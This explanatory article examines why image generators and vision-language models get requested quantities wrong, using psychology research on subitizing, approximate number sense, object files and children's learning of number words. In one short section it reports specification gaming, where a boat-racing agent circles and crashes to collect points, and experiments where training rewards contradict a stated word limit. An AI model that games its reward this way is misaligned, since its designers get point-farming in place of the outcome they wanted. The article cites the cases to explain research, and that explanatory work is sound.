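# What research on number perception shows about why generative models miss explicit requests

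## What is a specification failure, and how do these models work?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text or images in response to a request. They can get quantities wrong even when the request is unambiguous and the rest of the output is fine. For example, a user might ask an image generator for "a room with twelve chairs" and get a picture with nine. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. If a user uploads a photograph of twelve chairs and asks how many there are, the VLM might answer "ten".

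Psychologists have studied errors like these for a century, in adults, infants and animals. They study numerosity, which is the number of items in a set as a person or animal perceives it, whether or not they can name that number. Their experiments distinguish between having no sense of a quantity, sensing it roughly, and sensing it without being able to put it into words. Researchers now run versions of these experiments on generative models.

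The "twelve" in the first request is an explicit specification, meaning a requirement that the request states and that anyone can check the output against. Work on language models has a close equivalent. Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a test from 58 constraints of the kind that users add to a request, such as using a given word at least three times, and wrote code to check each one. Many such constraints are about quantity. In a set of about 5,000 prompts that *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) analyses, nearly a third of the 8,887 checkable constraints fix a number of paragraphs, words or sentences. (The prompts come from a collection of explicit instructions, so the share in everyday use is probably lower.)

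A specification failure is an output that violates an explicit specification, whatever the cause. Drawing nine chairs when the user asked for twelve is a clear example. Answering "ten" when the user asks how many chairs are in a photograph of twelve also counts. The user did not state the number, but did explicitly ask for it, and the photograph shows how many chairs there are. The definition leaves the cause open because the violation is visible before anyone knows whether the model lost the word "twelve", lost track of the chairs or had no means of counting them.

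### When the training target is wrong instead

In AI safety, by contrast, "specification" usually means the rules, rewards and examples through which designers tell a system what to aim for in training. A standard example, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells, is a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to drive in small circles and crash into other boats because this earned more points than finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, and some works, including *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), use "specification failure" itself to mean a flaw in the designers' criterion.

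The boat did what its designers rewarded, but they rewarded the wrong thing. The request for twelve chairs, by contrast, is correct, and the output doesn't follow it.

A model can miss even a correct request because its training target was badly chosen. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments in which the prompt states a word limit while the reward in training contradicts it. An answer that breaks the limit is then a specification failure, caused by what the designers rewarded. So the violation alone does not show what caused it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise says that investigators have to trace any failure to the objective, learning, execution or some mixture before they blame the objective.

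### Why number is a good test case

Two people who count the chairs in a picture will nearly always agree, but they could easily disagree about whether the chairs look "elegant". Numbers also have an order, so a counting error has a size and a direction. If a user asks for a wooden chair and gets a metal one, researchers can record little more than that the output is wrong. A picture with nine chairs instead of the requested twelve is wrong by three, and too low. Researchers can calculate the average and spread of a few hundred such errors, and check whether the errors grow with the number requested or cluster around a particular number. They can then compare the pattern with people's errors, which psychologists have measured closely.

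Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, score each miss as a share of the target and average over all trials:

error = |given number − target| / target

Producing nine chairs instead of twelve scores 3/12, or 0.25, and the answer "ten" scores 2/12, or about 0.17. The score doesn't show whether a number is too high or too low (fifteen chairs would also score 0.25), so a reader also needs the raw answers.

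### The naming task and the production task

The same researchers, at the University of Padova, adapted two tests that psychologists use with people. In a naming task, the experimenter shows a set and the participant states its number. In a production task, the experimenter states a number and the participant makes a set of that size. The naming task can test VLMs, and the production task can test image generators.

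For the naming task, Testolin and colleagues made fifty images for each kind of object and each number from one to ten. The objects were apples, people, butterflies, coloured dots and rows of clip art, all on a white background without overlap. The question was "How many apples are there in the picture?" or a variant with "objects" or "things". For each model, the researchers kept whichever wording gave the smallest errors, so a poor score is unlikely to be due to the phrasing. They also asked what the apple images showed, to check that the models recognised the objects.

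For the production task, the researchers used prompts such as "An image with 7 apples" and asked each model for a hundred images at a time. They counted the apples with an object detector, a program that draws a box around each item it finds. They tuned it against 4,000 images that one of them had labelled by hand. After tuning, the detector's own error was 0.05 on the scale above, so a small part of any production error may come from the detector.

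Before scoring, the researchers discarded answers with vague words such as "a few", and they prompted the generator again when the detector found nothing to count. A user would have called some of these excluded outputs failures too.

With text, too, stating how many words a paragraph contains is a naming task, and writing a paragraph of exactly fifty words is a production task.

### How a language model writes

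A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position. Each step adds its result to the vector already there, so the vector at any depth is the original one plus everything the earlier layers have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

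The model uses the vector at the last position to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. This loop keeps no separate count of the words written so far. If a task requires a count, the model has to compute it from the text with the same layers it uses for everything else.

### How a vision-language model reads a picture

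Most VLMs are language models with an extra part in front that turns a picture into vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3. The software cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a neural network called the vision encoder produces a vector for each patch. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the 4,096 vectors to 256. These are then converted to the same length as the language model's own vectors, and the results are called visual tokens.

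Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses less. It turns each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An image of the same size yields 784 visual tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025).

The visual tokens then join the words of the question in the sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that the language model handles them like the embeddings (vectors) of any other tokens. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, as it does with ordinary text.

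This procedure divides the picture into a grid rather than into chairs. Each of Gemma's 256 visual tokens starts from a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which might hold three distant chairs or one leg of a near one. The patches exchange information inside the encoder, so a token can reflect more than its own square. But in these designs the encoder processes the image without using the question, so it cannot treat chairs differently when the question is about chairs. To answer "twelve", the model's layers have to extract that number from a grid of vectors that are not sorted into objects.

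### How a diffusion model draws one

A diffusion model is an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. Engineers train it on pictures that they have deliberately spoiled. They take a picture x₀, mix it with random noise ε, and have the network estimate the noise from the mixture. In the notation of *Erase but Preserve* (2026), slightly simplified, the mixture at step t is

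xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as t grows. Newer relatives of the method learn a direction of movement from noise to picture instead of the noise itself, but Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that the variants rest on the same mathematics.

To make a new picture, the system runs the other way:

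1. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors.
2. A random number generator fills a grid with noise. This is the starting noise. The grid is usually a compressed form of the picture. In Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0, for instance, each side of the grid is sixteen times shorter than the picture's side in pixels.
3. The network receives the grid and the prompt vectors and estimates the noise. The program removes part of it and repeats the step. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shows images from 40 such steps, and from a faster version that needs 4.
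4. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

The model forms the picture's outlines in the early steps and its details in the later ones. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences each step. If the procedure is deterministic, the starting noise, the prompt and the settings together determine the picture. This is useful for experiments because, with the same prompt and settings, the same noise will produce the same nine chairs again, while new noise may produce ten.

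Some image generators are not diffusion models. OpenAI (2025) described DALL·E as a diffusion model but the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI declined to say which approach the later ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Products also add other components to the generator. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a separate language model that rewrites short prompts into detailed ones, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tool use. A rewriter might turn "twelve chairs" into "three rows of four chairs", which gives the generator a different request. So the diffusion model may not be the only reason a product gets the number right or wrong.

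### Representation, readout, probe and steering

Suppose an experimenter shows a VLM photographs of one to fifteen chairs and records its internal activity at one layer just before each answer. A real recording contains thousands of numbers, but in this invented example there are two, and the first rises by 0.5 for every chair. For the photograph of twelve chairs, the recording is (6.0, 1.3), and the model answers "ten".

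The first number is a representation of how many chairs there are, meaning that the model's internal activity carries this information and later steps could use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out these two conditions. The readout is the step that turns internal information into the model's answer. If the model was relying on the 6.0, the error arose in the readout.

The experimenter does not know in advance where in the model's internal activity to look, so they train a probe, a small classifier that estimates a quantity from that activity. The probe learns from recordings labelled with the true number of chairs. In this example, it would learn to double the first number and ignore the second, and it would return twelve for the problem photograph.

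The probe shows that the information was present, but not that the model had the right answer and failed to give it. Barez and colleagues stress that a model may carry information that its later layers never use, such as a leftover from earlier processing. The probe may also have picked up something that varies with number, like the amount of floor that the chairs cover. And a complicated probe can do the counting itself, in which case its success reflects the probe's abilities more than the model's. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and check how much better it does on the real ones. A probe that fails proves little either, since it may be too weak to find information that is there.

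To find out whether the model uses the number, the experimenter has to change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. Steering does this by replacing the activity h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α is the size of the change. In the example, adding 1.0 to the first number represents two more chairs. If the answer moves from "ten" to "twelve", and smaller and larger changes move it accordingly, the answer depends on that direction. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not be using the number, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

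Steering can disturb several things at once, and a direction that works on one set of pictures may fail on another. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence that the direction influences the output, but not as an explanation of how it does so.

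## How do people judge how many things they see?

Someone who glances at a table with three chairs knows immediately that there are three. Psychologists call this immediate recognition of small numbers subitizing. In a hall with forty chairs, the same person can estimate the number at a glance or count. Psychologists attribute the estimate to the approximate number system (ANS), a sense of quantity that adults share with infants and many animals. Counting is a routine that children have to learn. Each method produces its own pattern of errors, so researchers can often tell from a person's answers which one they used.

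### Subitizing

E. L. Kaufman and colleagues coined the word "subitizing" in 1949, from the Latin *subitus*, "sudden". When they flashed up to five or six dots for a fifth of a second, too briefly to count, people named the number almost without error. Most researchers now put the limit at about four.

The limit also shows in how long people take to judge how many dots there are when the dots stay in view. *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?* (Trick and Pylyshyn, 1994) reports that each extra item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds up to about four items, and 250 to 350 milliseconds beyond that. Going from one dot to four therefore adds at most 0.3 seconds, while going from five to eight adds between 0.75 and 1.05 seconds.

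Mandler and Shebo proposed in 1982 that people recognise small sets by their shape. As Trick et al. (1996) summarise the idea, one item forms a point, two form a line and three usually form a triangle, but beyond five, numbers have no distinctive shape. This fits how easily people recognise the six on a die, but not the results of a 1976 experiment in which Atkinson, Campbell and Francis used a flashgun to give people an afterimage of a row of white discs. The viewers could see all the discs for at least ten seconds, but could not look from one to the next because an afterimage moves with the eyes. They made no errors with up to four discs and regular errors with five or more. Two, three and four discs in a row all form a line, so shape alone cannot explain how the viewers told them apart.

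Trick and Pylyshyn's own explanation is that vision has a small stock of pointers, which attach to several items at once before the viewer pays attention to any of them. A person subitizes by registering how many pointers are in use, and has to count when there are more items than pointers. If this is right, subitizing should disappear when people need attention just to pick out the items, and it does when, for example, they have to find the red squares among red circles and blue squares. Trick and Pylyshyn also report that a misleading cue about where to look slows counting more than it slows subitizing.

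But subitizing does need some attention. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load*, gave people a second task to do at the same time. The more attention the second task took, the more errors people made, even with small sets. The limit of about four may still reflect how many pointers people have, but attaching those pointers takes attention.

### Object files

A pointer marks only where an item is. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed in 1992 that people also keep a temporary record of what each object is like, called an object file. In one of their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside two shapes, and after the letters vanished, the shapes moved. A letter then appeared in one of the shapes, and people named it faster if it had appeared in that shape before than if it had appeared in the other. They had evidently stored each letter with its object and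 kept that record as the object moved. People can keep only a few object files open at once.

Suppose someone watches movers carry three chairs into a room and opens an object file for each. Neither the files nor any other record contains the number three, which is only implicit in the fact that three files are open. The person can still notice if a chair is missing by matching the chairs to the files, without ever having represented how many there were.

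Feigenson and Carey (2003) determine whether an infant is using object files or the ANS by looking at what limits the infant's success. Infants using object files should succeed with up to about three items and fail with more, however different the two sets are. If they are using the ANS, success should depend on the ratio between the sets.

Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002), in *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, ran this test with crackers. An experimenter put crackers one at a time into two opaque containers while an infant of 10 or 12 months watched, then let the infant crawl to one of them. Each infant had only one trial, so it could not learn from earlier trials which choice was better.

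| Crackers in the two containers | Ratio | Infants who chose the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1:2 | 26 of 32 |
| 2 and 3 | 2:3 | 26 of 32 |
| 3 and 4 | 3:4 | 13 of 28 |
| 2 and 4 | 1:2 | 8 of 16 |
| 3 and 6 | 1:2 | 6 of 16 |

The size of the larger set can explain these results, but the ratio cannot, because infants chose two crackers over one but did not choose four over two, which is the same ratio. They succeeded when the larger set had three crackers or fewer. Their failure with two and four is striking because an infant who kept track of only three of the four crackers would still have had a reason to prefer that container. The infants behaved as if a set that was too large left them with nothing to compare, though a sample of sixteen can only suggest this.

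The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. Infants did care about getting more than three crackers, since 13 of 16 chose six over three when the crackers lay in full view on trays. Boredom with the longer sequences did not explain the results either, because 12 of 16 still chose two crackers over one when the experimenter doubled the movement per cracker. And 12 of 16 chose two crackers over one cracker plus a wave of the hand, so they were not just picking the container that had received more attention. Each 12-of-16 result falls short of statistical significance on its own, but across all the comparisons of one and two, 50 of 64 infants chose two.

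The last two experiments varied the size of the crackers. When infants could choose between one huge cracker and two small ones that together had half its area, 12 of 16 chose the huge one. When the total area was equal, only 6 of 16 chose the two crackers. So the infants' object files included the size of each cracker, and they compared the total amount of food. The number of crackers limited which sets they could compare but did not determine their choice.

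Adult rhesus monkeys show the same pattern with a slightly higher limit. In an earlier experiment that Feigenson and colleagues describe, monkeys chose four apple slices over three but did not reliably choose eight over three, even though the ratio makes that comparison much easier.

### The approximate number system

Infants can tell larger sets apart, and at a younger age. In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) relied on infants' tendency to look longer at something new. They showed one group of six-month-olds pictures of eight dots and another group pictures of sixteen dots until the infants lost interest. Then they showed both groups new pictures of each number. The infants looked for an average of 6.2 seconds at the new number and 4.7 seconds at the familiar one. Another sixteen infants, tested the same way with eight and twelve dots, looked equally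 long at both.

Sixteen dots usually cover more of the page than eight, so the infants might have noticed the area instead of the number. To prevent this, Xu and Spelke made the dots in the first series smaller when there were more of them, so that both groups saw the same average amount of black. In the test pictures all the dots were the same size, and the two total areas were about equally far from what the infants were used to. Density differed between the groups in the first series, and in the test pictures it lay halfway between the two values. An infant who responded only to area or density would therefore have found both test pictures equally new.

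Six-month-olds can tell two quantities apart only if one is at least about twice the other. This is an example of Weber's law, by which the smallest difference people can detect is a fixed proportion of the quantity they are judging. The proportion shrinks through childhood to about 15% in adults, so an adult can usually tell 115 dots from 100 without counting, but not 105 from 100.

Six-month-old infants can tell sixteen dots from eight, but twelve-month-olds don't choose four hidden crackers over two, although the ratio is the same. This is probably because the dots appeared all at once and were too numerous to track individually, while the crackers appeared one at a time and were then hidden. Feigenson and colleagues conclude that infants can both track individual objects and estimate larger quantities, but leave open what determines which ability they use. The cracker results therefore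 show only that infants didn't use their ability to estimate larger quantities in that task.

Researchers can study the ANS in adults by preventing them from counting. In *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999) used two tasks. In the production task, adults pressed a key a given number of times, too fast to count the presses even silently. In the naming task, they estimated the number of flashes in a rapid, irregular sequence. In both tasks, the average answer and the spread of answers grew in proportion to the target. Psychologists call this pattern scalar variability and measure it by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the coefficient is 0.15, the standard deviation of the answers is 3 for 20 items and 6 for 40 items.

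In one explanation, which Meck and Church proposed for animals in 1983, the ANS works like a container. Each item adds a cupful, and the final level represents the total. Memory for the level has noise proportional to the level.

Weber's law follows from scalar variability. Suppose a person makes independent estimates of two sets, n₁ and n₂, and picks the one with the larger estimate. If c is the coefficient of variation, the two estimates have standard deviations cn₁ and cn₂. The difference between the sets, measured in units of the combined noise, is

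d = (n₂ − n₁) / √(c²n₁² + c²n₂²) = (r − 1) / (c√(1 + r²))

where r = n₂/n₁. The set sizes have cancelled out, and only their ratio is left. With c = 0.15 and r = 1.15, d is about 0.66. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the person will be right about 74% of the time, whether the sets contain 20 and 23 items or 100 and 115.

Some researchers explain the law without scalar variability. They think the mind represents numbers on a logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise everywhere, which would also make people's ability to tell two numbers apart depend on their ratio. Cordes, Gelman and colleagues (2001), in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, object that animals and people can subtract one quantity from another, which would be hard on a logarithmic scale because equal distances on it represent equal ratios rather than equal differences.

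### How to tell an estimate from a count

People also make mistakes when they count, but their mistakes grow more slowly. Suppose one person estimates the number of chairs in a hall with a coefficient of variation of 0.2. Another counts them and has a 2% chance of skipping each chair, independently of the others. If there are n chairs, the standard deviations of their answers are

estimating: 0.2 × n

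counting: √(n × 0.02 × 0.98)

| | Average answer | Standard deviation | Chance of being exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating 20 chairs | 20 | 4 | 10% |
| Counting 20 chairs | 19.6 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Estimating 80 chairs | 80 | 16 | 2.5% |
| Counting 80 chairs | 78.4 | 1.25 | 20% |

Having four times as many chairs makes the spread of the estimates four times as large but only doubles the spread of the counts. If the person also counted some chairs twice, some of the errors in a count would normally cancel out. In this example they only skip chairs, so the average count is slightly too low.

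Plotting the standard deviation against n on logarithmic axes shows the difference. The slope is 1 if the standard deviation is proportional to n, and 0.5 if it is proportional to √n. The slope does not depend on how careful the person is. Someone with a 10% chance of skipping each chair would make larger errors than someone with a 2% chance, but both would have a slope of 0.5.

Cordes and colleagues tested this with adults who saw a numeral between 2 and 32 and pressed a key that many times as fast as they could. In one condition they said "the" aloud with every press, which kept them from counting. In the others they counted aloud, either normally or starting again at one after every ten. The researchers plotted the coefficient of variation instead of the standard deviation, which lowers each slope by 1, so they expected a slope of 0 for estimating and −0.5 for counting. The average slope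 was −0.06 when participants said "the", −0.51 when they counted normally and −0.69 when they counted in tens.

In terms of the standard deviation, these slopes are 0.94, 0.49 and 0.31. None differs reliably from the prediction, but the samples were small, with eight people in the first condition and five or six in the others. The slope for normal counting was also not quite reliably different from the slope expected for estimating, so the evidence is stronger for counting in tens.

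The value of 0.5 depends on the errors being independent. Someone who loses their place and recounts a row of chairs makes one large error, and if this happens more often in larger halls, the slope will be steeper. Researchers should therefore also look at individual answers, because a careful counter will be exactly right much of the time and occasionally far off, whereas estimates spread smoothly around the true number.

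### One system or two?

Many psychologists think people have one system for small sets and another for large ones. They point out that adults judge small sets too accurately for the ANS to be responsible. With a coefficient of variation of 0.15, estimates of three items would have a standard deviation of 0.45. Rounded to the nearest whole number, those estimates would be right only about 73% of the time, but adults are almost always right. Evidence from brain damage also supports the idea of two systems. Some patients with damage to both parietal lobes, near the top and back of the brain, skip or repeat items when they try to count larger sets but have no difficulty with sets small enough to subitize.

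Cordes and colleagues argue that people use a single system for small and large numbers. In their experiment, the coefficient of variation was the same for targets of two to five presses as for larger targets. However, participants made the presses one after another, while subitizing usually involves items that appear together. The researchers accept that people might represent small sets differently when the items appear together, although they doubt it. Vetter and colleagues also favour a single system, because distraction affected judgments of both small and large sets in their experiment.

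A newer argument is that the bend in people's performance at about four doesn't by itself prove that there are two systems, because one system with a limited capacity can be exact until that capacity runs out and approximate beyond it. *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics* (Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, 2024) builds on a model that Cheyette and Piantadosi published in 2020. The earlier model starts from how often people need to represent each number, which falls roughly as 1/n², so they need seven about a forty-ninth as often as one. With a limited number of bits, an efficient system will be precise about the common small numbers and allow more error in the rare large ones. If the variance it allows is inversely proportional to how often a number comes up, the variance grows as n² and the standard deviation grows as n, which is scalar variability.

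The 2020 model did not explain how people get a number from a picture. In the newer model, the system stores an uncertain memory of which positions in a scene contain objects. It assigns a probability to every possible arrangement, and the probability of "five" is the sum over all arrangements with five objects. No part of the model is designed to estimate number accurately, although it assumes that scenes with few objects are more common. It still reproduces subitizing, scalar variability and people's tendency to underestimate large sets. It also predicts that people subitize fewer items when they see them more briefly, which experiments confirm. The model resembles Trick and Pylyshyn's pointers, but its capacity is a continuous resource instead of a fixed number of slots.

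Cheyette and colleagues then compared people's memory for location with their estimates of number. A hundred participants did both tasks, and those who were better at noticing where a display had changed were also better at estimating number. The researchers calculated about the same capacity from each task. General alertness could explain part of the correlation, but it explains the similar capacities less easily.

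The cracker experiments are hard to explain with a single system. If infants had only a graded sense of how much was in each container, they should have told two from four more easily than two from three, but they did the reverse. However, Starr, Libertus and Brannon reported in 2013 that infants' ability to tell numbers apart depended on the ratio regardless of set size, as a single system would predict. One limited system now seems a serious alternative to two for adults looking at a picture, but object files still explain the results best for infants tracking hidden objects.

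These patterns are useful for diagnosis whatever causes the change in performance after four items. A person who is nearly perfect up to four items and shows scalar variability beyond that is behaving like a typical adult who cannot count the items.

### Number, or area and density?

A second dispute is about whether people perceive number at all. More apples on a table usually means more red, more outline and less space between the apples, and people could be judging any of these rather than number. An experimenter cannot hold all such features constant while changing the number. If the number of dots doubles, for example, either their total area or their average size must change.

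*Infants' Discrimination of Number vs. Continuous Extent* (Feigenson, Carey and Spelke, 2002) found that many studies of infants and small sets had not properly controlled for such properties. This matters because the infants who chose the huge cracker would have seemed to be choosing by number if all the crackers had been the same size.

Leibovich, Katzin and colleagues (2017) go further in *From "Sense of Number" to "Sense of Magnitude"*, proposing that people process number together with size, area and density when they compare sets, and that the sense of number may not be innate. Part of the evidence for this view is that people do worse when the cues conflict, for example when the set with more dots covers less area. *Right idea, wrong magnitude system* (2017), a reply published with their article, accepts that number is closely connected to other magnitudes but maintains that infants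 already represent it independently.

Clarke and Beck (2021), in *The number sense represents (rational) numbers*, reject the argument from conflicting cues, along with two others. Interference between cues is weak evidence that people don't represent number. When people have to pick the larger of the numerals 3 and 5, they are slower if the 3 is printed in larger type, but this doesn't suggest that they have no idea of five. Another argument Clarke and Beck reject is that a system which confuses seven with eight cannot represent seven. People also judge lengths imprecisely, but they are still judging length. Clarke and Beck propose that the ANS represents fractions such as 3.5 as well as whole numbers, though not irrational numbers such as √2. Critics answered that rational numbers depend on symbols. This part of the dispute is about how to describe what the ANS represents, so it would remain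 even if everyone agreed about the experiments.

Other experiments separate number from area more directly. When an experimenter joins pairs of dots with thin lines, people see fewer items, although they would see more if they judged number by the amount of ink. *Number As a Primary Perceptual Attribute* (Anobile, Cicchini and Burr, 2015) reports brain scans in which a region that responds to number reacted to thirteen dots with three joined pairs much as it did to ten separate dots. The visual system seems to divide the picture into objects before it estimates their number, and to treat two joined dots as one object.

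More evidence comes from adaptation, the effect that makes a still scene seem to drift after someone watches steady movement. After people look at 400 dots for about half a minute, a new patch of dots in the same place looks about half as numerous. Durgin objected in 2008 that people might be adapting to the density of the texture, and suggested that experiments across different senses would be a better test. Arrighi, Togoli and Burr ran such experiments in 2014 and found that a fast series of tones made a later series of flashes seem less numerous. They also found that a series of flashes in one spot changed how many dots people saw in a picture by about 30%. Neither tones nor flashes in a single spot have a texture, so density cannot explain these effects.

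When a picture is crowded, people judge number by density. Anobile and colleagues distinguish sets that people can subitize, larger sets in which each item is still separate, and sets so dense that the items merge into a texture. In the centre of vision, items begin to merge at about two per square degree, an area roughly the size of a fingertip at arm's length. Above that density, people's judgements follow a different law from Weber's. People's skill in mathematics is related to how well they judge number in less crowded pictures, but not to how well they judge texture.

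## Why can a child who sees three things fail to hand over three?

A child of two and a half may count five toys aloud and then hand over a random handful when asked for three. The child can see the difference between two toys and three, since even infants use object files to choose three crackers over two. But the child does not yet know which number the word "three" refers to, which takes most children many months to learn.

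### The Give-a-Number task

Karen Wynn showed this in studies published in 1990 and 1992 with the Give-a-Number task, a production task in which she gave children a bowl of objects and asked for various numbers of them. Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, used a version in which a Kermit the Frog puppet asks for toys from a pile of fifteen. Kermit starts by asking for one dinosaur. When the child gives the right number, he asks for the next higher number on the next trial, and when the child fails, he goes back to the previous number. The experimenter also asks the child to check the set by counting it, and to fix it if the count doesn't match the number requested.

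A child is credited with knowing a number word, such as "two", under three conditions:

1. When Kermit asks for two, the child gives two at least 67% of the time.
2. When he asks for other numbers, the child gives two no more than half as often.
3. The child meets the same standards for every smaller number.

A child who always handed over two toys would seem to know "two" if there were no rule about other requests. Psychologists call a child who can give one toy on request but not two a one-knower, and use two-knower, three-knower and four-knower in the same way. All these children are subset-knowers, because they know only some of the number words they can recite. A child who can give every number requested, up to six in this version, is a CP-knower. "CP" stands for the cardinal principle that the last word of a count gives the number of items in the set.

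Le Corre and colleagues tested fifty children between two and four years old.

| Level | Children | Average age | Number words they could recite, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not reliably give even one | 7 | 2 years 7 months | 8 |
| One-knowers | 7 | 2 years 6 months | 8 |
| Two-knowers | 10 | 3 years 4 months | 10.1 |
| Three- and four-knowers | 11 | 3 years 1 month | 8.8 |
| CP-knowers | 15 | 3 years 8 months | 8.7 |

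All fifty children could recite the number words to at least six, and the two-knowers knew more number words on average than the CP-knowers. So the children who failed to hand over five toys had already learned the word "five".

Wynn followed some children over time and found that they took four to five months to move from one level to the next, and about a year to get from one-knower to CP-knower. The process may take much longer, as it did in a 2021 study by Rousselle and Vossius listed in FORRT's *Children's acquisition of the number words and the counting system*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

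Handing over toys is harder than recognising a set, so Wynn also used a task that required only pointing. She showed children two cards, one with one more sheep than the other, and asked them to point to, say, the three sheep. One-knowers succeeded if one of the cards showed a single sheep. Otherwise they chose at random. Since the cards were in full view and the children had nothing to assemble, their difficulty was with the number word.

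Children know something about a number word before they can hand over that number. *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* used eye tracking instead of pointing and found that subset-knowers, as a group, picked out named sets of up to four items more often than chance. Earlier experiments by Sarnecka and Gelman, discussed in Sarnecka and Wright (2013), suggested that children know each number word refers to one specific number before they know which one.

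### Counting without knowing what it is for

Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out five principles of counting in 1978:

- **One-to-one:** each item gets exactly one number word.
- **Stable order:** the words always come in the same order.
- **Cardinal:** the last word gives the number of items in the set.
- **Abstraction:** any collection of things can be counted, whatever they are.
- **Order irrelevance:** the items can be counted in any order.

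Gelman and Gallistel argued that children have these principles before they learn to count aloud. Some young children count with their own list, such as "one, three, four, six", and always say it in the same order. Others occasionally count with the alphabet. They could hardly have learned to count this way from adults, so they seem to expect counting to use a fixed list.

But a child can follow the counting routine without understanding its purpose. Karen Fuson described a "last word rule", by which children answer "how many?" with the last word they said, even after a muddled count. In *How Counting Represents Number*, Sarnecka and Carey (2008) found that many subset-knowers count competently and have learned that the last word is the right answer. Yet only children who could give every number tested understood that adding one item to a set means moving one word forward in the counting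 list.

The difference is clearest when a child has handed over the wrong number and then counted it correctly. Le Corre and colleagues asked children in this position to fix the set. Seven of ten CP-knowers always changed it in the right direction, while eleven of nineteen subset-knowers never did. The subset-knowers usually left the toys as they were and insisted the number was right. In Wynn's study, some children changed the count instead of the set, so a child who had given three toys when asked for five might count them "one, two, five".

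Gelman objected that such tasks are too demanding, because a child who understands counting might still forget the number requested while assembling the set. She gave children an easier task, showing them a card with stickers and asking "What's on this card?" Most young three-year-olds counted correctly and gave a matching total on at least half the trials. But some of them may already have been CP-knowers, so Le Corre and colleagues gave the same children both kinds of task. With a few exceptions, those who failed Give-a-Number also failed the easier tasks, so the demands of assembling a set don't explain most of the failures.

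Children who understand counting still make mistakes. Fuson (1988) separated errors in matching words to points, such as pointing at a toy without saying a word, from errors in matching points to objects, such as skipping a toy. Children also go back and recount toys because they lose track of where they are. Le Corre and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in their scoring. If Kermit asked for four toys and a child handed over five after counting them as "four", the child got credit for understanding the request and using the right method.

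### How number words get their meaning

Le Corre and Carey (2008) note in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations* that most researchers agree that the list of number words is the first explicit representation of the natural numbers that children master. Researchers disagree about how the words get their meaning.

In Susan Carey's account, a child looking at three toys has three object files open, but these last only a moment, so the child needs something more permanent to attach the word "three" to. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* gives the example of a remembered group, "Mommy, Daddy, and me". If the child can pair each toy with one member of that group, the word "three" applies. Because only a few object files can be open at once, this method works only for the first three or four number words, which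 would explain why subset-knowers get stuck there.

At this stage the rest of the list is a series of sounds in a fixed order. Carey (2004) proposes that the child then notices an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object to a set. The child infers from "one", "two" and "three" that whenever a number word refers to sets of n items, the next word refers to sets of n + 1. This process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, would explain why children learn the first few words months apart and then seem to learn the others all at once.

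*The Cultural and Evolutionary History of the Real Numbers* (Gallistel, Gelman and Cordes, 2005) starts from the ANS instead. If the ANS works like Meck and Church's container, it already follows the main counting principles: each item adds one cupful, the levels always come in the same order, and the last level represents the whole set. On this account, the child notices that counting aloud works the same way and concludes that the words refer to the same quantities as the levels.

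Gallistel and colleagues also argue that object files are a poor foundation for arithmetic. To compare two sets of three toys, a child would need six files open at once, which is more than people can manage. Object files also could not represent the result of adding three and three.

But the container's levels are noisy, so it is hard to see how a child could learn from them that "seven" means exactly seven. Gallistel and colleagues suggest that the exactness might come from the words, since "seven" and "eight" are distinct, with no gradual change from one to the other. Leslie, Gelman and Gallistel (2008), in *The generative basis of natural number concepts*, propose that children also have innate concepts of exactly one and of exact equality.

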